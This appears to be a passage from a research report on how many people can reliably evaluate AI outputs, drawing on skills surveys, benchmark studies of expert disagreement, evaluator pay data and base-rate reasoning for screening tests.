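Researchers could measure how hard judging is directly by having people judge answers already known to be right or wrong. In one such study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), everyday users had 45 to 50 minutes to judge 17 answers that an AI system had given to maths problems, some with the system's explanation and some without. If participants in such a study also answered some of the survey questions that the OECD has released, researchers could put the judging tasks on the survey's scale instead of matching them by eye.

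### Rating the demands directly

Matching also fails when nothing in the survey resembles the task. An alternative is to rate the task against written descriptions of each level of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, called ADeLe, for the questions that researchers use to test AI models. The work has since appeared in *Nature*.

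ADeLe has 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how much time it takes. Each level has a description and three examples.

OpenAI's GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 AI benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86), which suggests that the model and the people understood the descriptions in much the same way. This agreement can't show that the levels are right, because Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true values to check the levels against.

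The system was built for AI models, but its logic also applies to human evaluators. In one illustration, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and faces a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, and its high third ability doesn't make up for that. Similarly, an evaluator who reads very well may be unable to judge an output that depends on statistics.

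The scale for time captures difficulty that comes from a task's length, which a single survey question can't show. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten easy additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right, which leaves ten chances to make a mistake. Similarly, an evaluator who judges each of ten simple claims with 95% accuracy will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. The long search answers in *Mind2Web 2* may have led people to make mistakes in this way.

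ADeLe scores guessing separately, as the percentage chance that a guess will fail. A question with four options scores 75, so a choice between two outputs would score 50. ADeLe also defines ability as the level at which success is 50% likely, while the survey uses 67%, so their scores are not interchangeable.

ADeLe's levels were also meant to show how rare an ability is. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale meant that a tenth as many people in the world would succeed. If that held, a developer could estimate how many people could do a task from its rating.

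Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the rule against human test results. They write the level L of a question as

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly and B is the number by which success is divided at each step. The rule of thumb sets B at 10.

Their data came from five sources, none of them the Survey of Adult Skills. Two were PISA and TIMSS, international tests of schoolchildren. The third was ICAR, a free reasoning test that large numbers of mostly young volunteers had taken. The fourth was a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older Britons. The fifth was ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States had answered.

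None of these groups represents the world, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the world's population would do. One PISA question gives a formula linking the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks how fast he walks. Of the 15-year-olds tested, 19% answered correctly. The researchers gave a model the question, the 19% and a description of the pupils, and asked what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would answer correctly. The model had to allow for age, schooling, health and forgetting after leaving school. Five models answered 27 differently worded versions of each request.

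No one has tested the whole world, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models the success rate of one group, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, about half the 6.8-point error from assuming that everyone did as well as the group.

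The method failed on TIMSS. The models were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 points for the group's own unadjusted rate. The models did best for countries such as the United States, England and Australia. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the real results for a cluster that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a problem for a method meant to describe the whole world, because most people live in countries unlike the United States or England.

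With that caution, the results suggest that the rule of ten is wrong for most of the scales:

| Scale | People who succeed, divided at each step by |
|---|---|
| Time needed | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

Three steps up the quantitative reasoning scale would therefore divide the number of people who succeed by about five, compared with a thousand under the rule of thumb. The lines that Romero and colleagues fitted are rough. On the scale for understanding other people's minds, the levels meant to be harder came out easier, probably because there were too few questions.

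Many correct answers to hard questions come from people who would often get similar questions wrong, so these figures don't necessarily mean that capable evaluators are far more common than the survey implies. By a rough calculation from the OECD's numeracy success rates and the share of adults at each level, adults would answer about 49% of Level 3 questions and about 32% of Level 4 questions correctly, a drop of about a third. Over the same step, from a difficulty of 300 to one of 350, the share of adults who would get at least 67% of questions right falls much more sharply, from 26% to 7%.

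The world population is also an odd standard for recruitment because it includes babies, as Romero and colleagues point out. The survey is the better source for how many adults in the countries it covers have a given level of skill.

ADeLe could still help with the weakest step of the estimate, matching a task to survey questions. If people or models rated the task and the questions on the same 18 scales, a developer could look for questions with ratings similar to the task's. The developer could also use the ratings to identify tasks that score high on a knowledge scale, since the survey has no questions that match them.

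## From general skill to technical expertise

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot who has to pay for a broken boiler and pastes in the lease, which makes the tenant responsible for repairs. The chatbot answers that the tenant must pay. The answer is wrong because, in this example, a statute makes landlords responsible for heating whatever the lease says. An evaluator with a very high literacy score who didn't know the statute would find the clause in the lease and approve the answer, while a housing lawyer would know the statute and reject it.

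The lawyer also has to read well, because leases are long and full of exceptions. But a high survey score can't show whether someone knows the statute, and adding more strong readers would only repeat the error, since the lease does contain the clause. The same problem arises with medical advice and proofs. A dose may match the leaflet and still be dangerous for someone who takes another drug, and a proof may use a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

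### What outsiders can look up

A strong reader could search for the statute. The best-known measurement of how much searching helps comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field reached 34%, despite having unlimited web access and spending an average of more than half an hour per question.

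Each question has four options. After a rough correction for lucky guesses, the experts knew about 53% of the answers, more than four times the outsiders' share of about 12%.

GPQA's questions exaggerate the gap between experts and outsiders that a developer would meet in ordinary work, because their writers designed them to be hard to answer by searching. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, exaggerates it further because it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPQA shows that people with general ability and a search engine can fail almost completely on specialist material, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on the questions people ask chatbots.

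The experts' own score matters as much for recruitment. Even with the flawed questions excluded, they got about one in four questions wrong in their own field. A developer who required 95% accuracy on material this hard could not assume that a PhD student or graduate in the subject would reach it.

### What a degree guarantees

Developers can see a degree on a CV but not a literacy score. The OECD reports that across OECD countries, 60% of adults aged 25 to 64 with a tertiary qualification (a university degree or similar) score at Level 3 or above in literacy, and 13% score at Level 1 or below.

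Graduates' reading skills also differ between countries. More than 80% of graduates in Finland and Japan reach Level 3. In Chile, the average graduate scores 249, below the OECD average of 259 for all adults in that age range. Some people without degrees also read well, including the 12% of adults who never finished upper secondary school but reach Level 3.

The published figures do not show how many graduates reach Level 4. A bell curve fitted to the graduates' average of 283 and the 13% at the bottom would put about a fifth of them there. The true share may be lower, because the curve doesn't match the 60% at Level 3 or above very well.

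Skills also change after graduation. The OECD compared graduates who were 25 to 34 in the survey's first round with graduates about ten years older in the latest round, who belong to roughly the same generation. The average score had fallen by 12 points, and by 20 points for the generation that was 45 to 54 in the first round. An experienced professional may therefore know far more about a field than a recent graduate but read unfamiliar text somewhat less well.

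Degrees are still useful because, as the OECD points out, qualifications also represent specialised knowledge. A law degree is decent evidence that someone has studied leases but weaker evidence that they will understand a forty-page one, so a developer needs to check both legal knowledge and reading skill.

### A funnel for one field

To estimate how many specialists could evaluate an output, a developer can start with all working-age adults and narrow the group one step at a time. The table illustrates this method for the boiler question in an invented country, and every number in it is an assumption.

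| Step | Share who remain | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults | | 100,000,000 |
| Trained in law | 1 in 200 | 500,000 |
| Still practising | 60% | 300,000 |
| Willing to do evaluation work | 5% | 15,000 |
| Know housing law well | 10% | 1,500 |

Official statistics could replace two of the assumptions. Censuses and labour-force surveys often record the subject of people's degrees, which shows how many people trained in a field. Employment statistics and professional registers show how many practise. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used official American employment and wage estimates for 831 occupations to choose 44 for a test of AI models on professional work. A developer could take headcounts from the same kind of source. The counts need some care, because a register may include lawyers who no longer practise, while employment statistics leave out retired lawyers,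 who may still know the law well and have time to spare.

No official source counts the people willing to evaluate AI outputs. micro1 (2026), which recruits professionals to produce training data and evaluations for AI developers, said in January that more than 1,000 lawyers worked through it. Its *Expert support program* reports "tens of thousands of experts" across all fields. These are one company's claims about its own workforce, and they give a minimum for the number of people willing to do the work at the pay it offers. They don't show what share of professionals would be willing, because nobody knows how many lawyers, for example, saw the offer and ignored it.

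That share has a large effect on the result. The funnel would end with 300 people if 1% of practising lawyers were willing, and 6,000 if 20% were.

By the earlier bell-curve estimate, about 550,000 of the country's adults would score above 400 in literacy. If 5% of them were willing to evaluate, there would be 27,500 very strong readers, compared with 15,000 lawyers of any kind and 1,500 who know housing law. Under these assumptions, specialist knowledge is scarcer than reading skill.

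Lawyers almost certainly read better than the general population, since legal training selects for reading skill and then exercises it for years. Multiplying the two estimates, which gives about eight people (0.55% of the 1,500 housing lawyers), would therefore almost certainly give too low a number. The developer has to test the lawyers to find out how many are good enough.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of how much work the group can do. In the GDPval study, experts took more than an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work. At that pace, the 1,500 housing lawyers could judge at most 2,500 outputs a week if each gave five hours and three of them judged every output.

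### How often experts agree

GDPval hired professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write realistic tasks from their own work. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts from the same occupations then compared work by people and AI models on these tasks without knowing which was which. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time (Patwardhan et al.).

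Agreement can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that each comparison has one correct answer, that every expert finds it with the same probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

p is about 82% for 71% agreement. The real figure would be lower if the graders shared errors, but it could be higher because they considered style and layout as well as correctness. GDPval had no group of outsiders, so it can't show how much the experts' training improved their judgements.

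Physicians have produced a much larger record of disagreement. HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI models on medical conversations, drew on 262 physicians. Some of them judged whether particular answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

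Chance alone could account for much of the physicians' 77.5% agreement. They marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 65% of cases. The actual agreement is only about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

Removing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce this disagreement. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and excluding the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate. Most of the variation came from how particular physicians judged particular cases. Borgohain and Mariathas connect this to an old finding about clinical reasoning, that a doctor's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. If that holds for evaluation work, a physician's good record on some medical outputs is weak evidence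 of how well they will judge others.

Matching physicians to their own specialty made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence, though, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had judged, and the inference was shaky. The last step of the funnel, from lawyers in general to housing lawyers, could still matter a great deal.

Missing information did matter. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know. They disagreed on 13% of cases in which medicine had no settled answer, the same rate as for cases with no uncertainty. Filling gaps in the information costs less than finding better doctors, but it would do little to reduce disagreement, because this difference explained only about 3% of the variation.

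Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsy slides with borderline abnormal cells and gave the same reading only 53% of the time.

### When experts hold different standards

Psychiatrists disagreed even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They first spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and practising. Each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

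The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

The lowest value was for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the lenient one had given a 4.

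The two psychiatrists disagreed about what a chatbot should do. Neither had misread anything, and an average of 3 would not represent either view. Coyne's advice to split the question would work well. Both psychiatrists could reliably say whether a response contains the reminder, and the developer could then decide openly whether to require it.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different clinical philosophies, which more training would not remove. Their evidence is good on the limits of AI and weaker elsewhere. The correlation for correctness, which they defined as conformity with clinical evidence, was only 0.204, and disagreement about what the evidence supports is closer to a factual dispute than a philosophical one. The correlation also falls when the responses are similar in quality, because there is little real difference to detect. Ratings were typically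 about half a point from their average on the five-point scale, so the psychiatrists agreed more closely than the correlations suggest.

The three psychiatrists nonetheless disagreed most where mistakes could do the most harm, on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. They disagreed least about attention deficit disorder. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession, and Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can happen, without claiming to know how common it is.

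This kind of disagreement makes the funnel harder to use. Its last step should count the people who meet an accuracy threshold, but measuring accuracy requires a correct answer. The statute gives one for the boiler question, but there may be none when evaluators judge a reply to someone in despair. In that case, the number of qualified psychiatrists is only the number of informed opinions available.

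### The claim that 1% of professionals qualify

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that only about 1% of people in any profession can do the most demanding evaluation work, and that this group will become a bottleneck.

Esposito and Zhang's argument starts from the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models. As models improve, they all answer the easy questions correctly, so developers must keep replacing old questions with harder ones to tell the models apart. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. As a hypothetical example, if a question of difficulty d took d² hours to write, going from difficulty 1 to 2 would add 3 hours, and going from 9 to 10 would add 19. They argue that ten thousand ordinary evaluators can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would mostly produce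 more easy questions.

The reasoning is plausible, and the GPQA results fit it. But the accelerating cost is an assumption of the model, so the model can't also be evidence for it.

The 1% is an assumption too. Esposito and Zhang describe people who combine deep expertise with judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill at designing tests. They did not test a sample of professionals and count how many had all four. The true share depends heavily on how common each quality is. If a fifth of experts had each of the other three, and the qualities were unrelated, 0.8% would have them all. If half had each, 12.5% would. In the invented country, those shares would amount to 2,400 and 37,500 practising lawyers, without accounting for whether they want the work.

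The claim also concerns people who can write hard test questions. Judging an answer to the boiler question takes legal knowledge, but not a talent for inventing questions that AI models get wrong. Even if the 1% figure were right, it would probably understate how many people could serve as evaluators.

### What the pay data show

Esposito and Zhang use pay as evidence of scarcity. Their records cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did evaluation and training work through micro1. These people earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than they reported earning in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and rare credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while those on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the pay premium was 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter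 of tasks than on the easiest.

The last comparison is the most useful because it suggests that clients pay more for difficult judgement even among similar people. The average premium is much less informative. Suppose micro1 offers two lawyers $150 an hour. One earns $120 at her firm and accepts, so the data show a 25% premium. The other earns $300 and declines, so he doesn't appear in the data. We would therefore expect an average premium among people who accept such work, whether or not evaluators are scarce. Part of the premium may also compensate for irregular hours and job insecurity.

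micro1 has tens of thousands of experts, and the dataset covers a little over 1,000 of them, so how they were selected could also affect the result. The data come from a working paper that Esposito and Zhang list as still in preparation.

They also have a commercial connection to the company. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the company's page for the paper, and Zhang is at Harvard University. The two wrote a companion paper with micro1's founder and chief executive, Ali Ansari, and Ava Fitoussy of the University of California, Berkeley. micro1's *Ali Ansari*, a profile of the founder, describes the business as supplying "expert-led data and evaluation" to leading AI developers, with revenue of more than $200 million a year. A company that sells expert judgement benefits if its customers believe it is rare and worth a premium. In January, six months before the paper appeared,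 micro1 told readers that its lawyers earned about 20% more than in traditional firms.

The connection is a reason to want independent data before relying on the figures, though it doesn't make them false. The companion paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), can't provide that data because it derives pay differences from a theoretical model in which people with rare skills move to the tasks that reward them best. The model predicts a premium if skilled judgement is in short supply, but it can't show how short the supply is.

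Specialist judgement is expensive, whatever the true premium. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. To test a single model, the GDPval researchers collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. If each comparison took an hour at $500, the total would be $990,000, though most professionals charge far less than oncologists and an expert could rank several models' work in one sitting.

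Higher pay can draw more of the existing lawyers or doctors into evaluation work, but it takes years to train new ones. In the short run, a developer can also ask for fewer judgements. Unell and colleagues studied how to check whether an AI judge agrees with human experts when the experts have time to label only some of the outputs. They had other AI models score all the outputs first, then chose a small batch on which the AI judge agreed with those models about as closely as it did across the full set. This took about a third fewer human labels than using randomly chosen batches.

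## Where skilled evaluators live and whose views they bring

In the Survey of Adult Skills, the share of adults who reach Level 4 or 5 in literacy ranges from 35% in Finland to 2% in Chile and Lithuania. To find 1,000 adults at that level by random testing, a developer would have to test about 2,900 people in Finland, compared with 50,000 in Chile.

Where someone went to school can matter as much as how long they stayed. According to the OECD, Finns who finished upper secondary school but have no degree average 288 points in literacy, which is higher than the average for graduates in 19 of the 31 countries and economies that took part.

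### From shares to head counts

A developer would find strong readers faster where their share is higher, but the number available also depends on population. The table below estimates that number for four countries by multiplying the share by a rounded population figure.

| Country | Average literacy score | Adults aged 16–65 | Share at Level 4 or 5 | People at Level 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
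| Finland | 296 | 3.4 million | 35% | 1.2 million |
| Lithuania | 238 | 1.8 million | 2% | 36,000 |
| Chile | 218 | 13 million | 2% | 260,000 |
| United States | 258 | 215 million | about 14% (estimate) | 30 million |

The United States has about 25 times as many strong readers as Finland, although its average score is 38 points lower. Chile has about seven times as many as Lithuania, although strong readers make up the same share of adults in both countries.

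The American share is an estimate from two published OECD figures. The average score in the United States is 258, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is more than 160 points. On a bell curve that gap is 2.56 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is at least 62 points and about 14% of adults score 326 or more.

A wider spread of scores puts more people at the top. The Slovak Republic's average is 254, four points below the American average, but the gap between the same two scores is less than 115 points there. By the same calculation, at most 5% of Slovak adults are at Level 4 or above. The estimated share scoring above 400 is about 1.1% for Americans and at most 0.06% for Slovaks, roughly a twentyfold difference.

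The method works reasonably well at Level 4. It gives at most 2.5% for Lithuania, where the survey found 2%, and at most 32% for Finland, where the survey found 35%. The estimates above 400 are much less certain because no published shares exist to compare them with.

Language also limits how far these counts apply, because a Finn's literacy score is weak evidence of how well that person reads English. Some of Finland's 1.2 million strong readers could judge an English legal summary as well as a Finnish one, but we can't tell from the survey how many. Numeracy probably transfers better between languages, and 31% of Finns reach Level 4 or 5 in it.

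### Countries outside the OECD survey

No African country took part in the 2023 survey, yet African workers do a good deal of evaluation. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) cites Okolo's research on how developers rely on underpaid workers in regions such as Africa to filter toxic content and provide human feedback.

The best available measurements come from the World Bank's STEP (Skills Towards Employability and Productivity) programme. *Education, Skills and Labor Market Outcomes* (Roseth, Valerio and Gutiérrez, 2016) describes the programme's household surveys of 2012 and 2013, which covered people aged 15 to 64 in towns and cities. In eight countries (Armenia, Bolivia, Colombia, Georgia, Ghana, Kenya, Ukraine and Vietnam), people took a full reading test based on the OECD's and scored on the same 500-point scale. The World Bank's *STEP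 Kenya Working Dataset* (2015) covers 3,894 people.

*Measuring Adult Skills in Developing Countries* (Valerio, 2021) reports that more than half of the adults tested in Kenya, Ghana and Bolivia scored below Level 2, compared with an OECD average of 26%. It also reports that reaching Level 2 takes nine years of schooling in Vietnam and Finland, twelve in Colombia and Chile, and sixteen in Kenya, Ghana and Bolivia, about as long as it takes to earn a bachelor's degree.

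The Center for Global Development's *Literacy of Adults in Developing Countries* (2016) found that university graduates in urban Kenya and Ghana read less well on average than people in OECD countries who left school after junior secondary. Adults in urban Vietnam scored just below the OECD average, much better than expected for the country's income.

These averages don't describe the people who work as evaluators in Nairobi or Accra. Companies can choose the strongest applicants, and younger adults read better than older ones in almost every country. People who were 15 to 24 when STEP tested Kenya are now in their late twenties and thirties.

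For evaluation, the number of strong readers is more useful than the average score. Chile offers a rough guide for Kenya because 53% of its adults also score below Level 2. In Chile, 2% of adults are strong readers, at Level 4 or above. If the same share held among the roughly ten million working-age adults in Kenya's towns, about 200,000 would be strong readers, more than five times as many as in Lithuania. This is a guess, because the two countries are similar at the bottom of the scale but could differ at the top.

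The OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* gives two reasons to be careful when comparing the surveys. STEP tested only urban adults, and each agency that collected the data chose its own quality controls. An OECD working paper, *Assessing adults’ skills on a global scale*, adds that the two programmes also estimated people's scores differently, which can affect comparisons between countries. The paper found little evidence of a problem with the reading test itself.

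The absence of rural adults probably makes national skills look higher than they are, since schooling tends to be better in towns. This matters less for recruitment, because online work requires a reliable internet connection, which is also more common in towns. The age of the data is a harder problem. STEP's tests are linked to the first round of the OECD survey, and Kenya's results are thirteen years old.

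### Languages with few evaluators

A Kenyan who reads English well may also be one of the few people available to judge a chatbot's answers in a smaller Kenyan language. Marivate argues that developers and researchers can now build systems for many such languages faster than anyone can find evaluators. Evaluators need a deep knowledge of the language and its speakers, beyond the ability to read it, to check whether an answer is fluent, accurate, safe and culturally appropriate.

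Marivate shows how little of the world's linguistic variety current tests cover:

| Region | Languages | Languages covered by tests or datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | fewer than 80 |
| Southeast Asia | about 1,300 | 36 |
| South Asia | about 800 | 29 |
| The Americas | more than 1,000 | fewer than 25 |

These figures count datasets, so they are only indirect evidence of a shortage of people. A language with millions of educated speakers may lack a test because nobody has paid for one. Marivate's survey of the field is also a selective review by someone who helped build African language research, as the paper states. Some of the evidence does concern people, though. In the early datasets, one person sometimes labelled all the material for a language.

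Small languages have a shortage of skilled evaluators simply because they have few speakers. The earlier funnel began with 100 million adults and ended with 1,500 practising lawyers who knew housing law and were willing to evaluate. Under the same assumptions, a language with 100,000 adult speakers would have one or two, so a developer could not get three independent opinions on a tenancy question at any price.

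Replacing human evaluators with an AI judge is riskiest in these languages because the models are also weaker in them. On AfroBench, a set of tests in 64 African languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best among commercial models, averaging 59%. Newer models may do better, but someone who knows the language has to confirm it.

Recruitment may also depend on terms other than pay. Marivate describes communities that did intensive labelling work but got little recognition, money or control over the resulting models. Some communities now use licences that let speakers keep ownership of language data. Agreeing on such terms takes time, so a developer can't count every fluent speaker as available.

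### Who passes a skills test

A developer who hires only people with high scores also changes the group's age, education and background. The OECD reports these average gaps in literacy:

| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | People who finished upper secondary school | 33 |
| People who finished upper secondary school | People who did not | 43 |
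| Native-born adults with native-born parents | Foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents | 44 |
| Adults with a graduate parent | Adults with no parent who finished upper secondary school | 50 |
| Women | Men | 3 |

People aged 55 to 65 have the lowest average scores in almost every country, and those aged 25 to 34 have the highest across the OECD. Men score 10 points higher than women in numeracy.

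The gap for migrants shrinks from 44 points to 28 when the OECD accounts for differences in age, education and other characteristics. But a hiring test with a fixed pass mark uses people's actual scores, so the full 44-point gap affects who gets hired.

When two groups have different average scores, the proportions scoring near the top of the scale differ more in relative terms than the averages do. Native-born adults with native-born parents average 267, and foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents average 222. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the overall standard deviation of 55, 14% of the first group and 3% of the second reach Level 4. The foreign-born group would then make up about 4% of the people who reach that level, compared with 15% of all adults. If its scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 65, its share would be 6 to 7%.

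A developer could correct these proportions by testing more people from the foreign-born group. Under the first set of assumptions, finding 100 evaluators at Level 4 takes about 800 tests of randomly chosen adults. If 15 of those 100 are to be foreign-born, it takes about 1,100 tests. With a minimum score of 400 points, the same correction would more than double the number of tests.

The corrected group would still be unrepresentative in other ways. For example, migrants who read at Level 4 in the language of their new country are more likely than other migrants to have a degree. A group with the right number of foreign-born evaluators might therefore still not reflect the views of foreign-born people in general.

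Some migrants with low scores read very well in their first language, so the developer should test people in the language of the outputs they will judge.

For numeracy, the recruitment method affects the balance between men and women. If scores follow a bell curve with the 10-point gap between men and women, women would make up about 43% of adults at Level 4 or above and 39% of those scoring above 400. A developer who instead recruited people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics would start from a group that is less than a third women. These graduates average 304 in numeracy, compared with 285 for other graduates, but a developer who tested people directly would find the same skill in a more balanced group.

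Because of these gaps, a skills test would leave out many older people, migrants and people with little schooling, and a developer would have no way of knowing what those people think. The gaps are not evidence that high scorers have different opinions about how a chatbot should behave.

### Which people each role needs

Whether it is a problem to leave these people out depends on what the evaluators are for. Coyne's three roles, which are extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence and exercising authority, lead to different choices throughout the process:

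| What evaluators do | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | What to do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' answers | Usually take the majority view |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | See whether evaluators agree | Usually take the majority view |
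| Provide evidence about community opinion | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement | Choose a rule that is fair |

Because evaluators can share an error, items with answers established in some other way are a better check on factual work than agreement.

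Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. Its designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft minimum for evaluator applicants. An unrepresentative group of evaluators isn't a defect for this purpose. If the designers are mostly young graduates, the people who agree with them may well be too.

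The same year, Anthropic instead let evaluators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Coyne classes this as evidence, because Anthropic relied on the evaluators' own judgement. But what counts as harmful depends partly on values, so choosing people who write sophisticated conversations gives the values of articulate people more influence.

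"Jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues, gives the developer authority over whose views count. It predicts how each individual evaluator would judge an output, and the developer then decides which groups should make up the jury and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues argue that someone has to choose, because no system can satisfy every user.

These roles can conflict within a single process. Suppose a developer recruits a representative group to decide what counts as offensive, then removes everyone who often disagrees with the designers. Those who remain no longer represent the public, and they were not chosen for their knowledge either. Coyne warns that a company could then present its own preferences as the public's decision and appear less responsible for any resulting harm.

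Evaluators should therefore be chosen for skill when they judge a medication dose and for representativeness when they judge whether a song lyric is offensive. Coyne thinks companies may largely decide a chatbot's style for themselves, such as whether it sounds excited or neutral, because the chatbot is their product and the public has little claim to a say.

Even factual questions require more than reading and numeracy. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in certain social positions can notice things that outsiders miss. A recent migrant may see that a chatbot's advice about a residence permit would make someone miss a deadline, while a stronger reader who has never applied for a permit might approve the advice. A panel that checks facts may therefore need people from varied backgrounds to be accurate, though their proportions need not match the population's.

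### Separate panels and mixed questions

Coyne advises splitting the task into separate questions and using different evaluators, instructions and checks for each quality that a developer wants in a model. The main argument for this is that a high pass mark improves a panel that checks facts but makes a panel meant to represent the public less representative. Coyne also cites experiments in which judging each aspect of an answer separately worked better than giving a single overall judgement. If other people judge tone and values, scarce experts can spend their time on what only they can check.

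Separate panels cost more to recruit, and training on their judgements takes more computing power. A more serious objection is that ordinary questions often mix facts and values.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her 84-year-old father should have a hip replacement. Surgeons can check the complication rate in the answer. How much to value less pain and more independence against the risk of dying in hospital is not a surgical question, and older people have a strong claim to be heard on it. (A panel that matched the OECD survey's population would have nobody over 65.)

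The two panels may prefer different answers. Answer A gives the correct risk, and 30% of the representative panel find it acceptable. Answer B is more reassuring but understates the risk, and 80% find it acceptable. If the developer combines the judgements into one reward, it has to choose a weight w for correctness:

reward = w × correctness + (1 − w) × acceptability.

If A scores 1 for correctness and B scores 0, A scores higher overall only if w is more than a third. Neither panel has chosen that number. Coyne acknowledges the problem but points out that any single reward already contains such a weighting, even if nobody has stated it. The developer can ask who should set the weight in the same way that it asks who should judge the answers.

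It could avoid the trade-off in this case by having the surgeons reject B first, so that the representative panel chooses only among accurate answers. This works when an answer contains a plain error, but less well when every sentence is true and the answer leaves out a rare complication. Whether the omission is misleading depends on how common the complication is, which surgeons know, and on how much patients would care about it, which surgeons may not know.

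The same difficulty arises in one of Coyne's own examples, whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won but would let a representative group decide how the chatbot responds. One panel can establish the fact and another can decide whether the chatbot should state it, but if the second panel votes for refusal, users will not get the correct answer. The developer still has to decide whether a public vote can justify withholding it.

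A jury trial is one model for combining the two kinds of panel. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. In the hip replacement case, surgeons could act as witnesses and explain the risks to a representative panel before it judges the answers. They would have to explain them very clearly, because about one in four members of a panel drawn at random from OECD countries would score at Level 1 or below in literacy.

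## Screening individual evaluators

A developer can use surveys and headcounts to estimate how many capable people a country has, but needs a test to tell which applicants are capable. When capable people are rare, even a good test can pass more unsuitable people than suitable ones.

### Why most people who pass may be unsuitable

A developer might have 1,000 applicants to judge answers like the one about the heat pump, of whom 50 (5%) can do so reliably. If it gives them a test that 90% of the capable applicants and 10% of the others pass, 45 capable people would pass, along with 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 people who pass, or 32%, would be capable.

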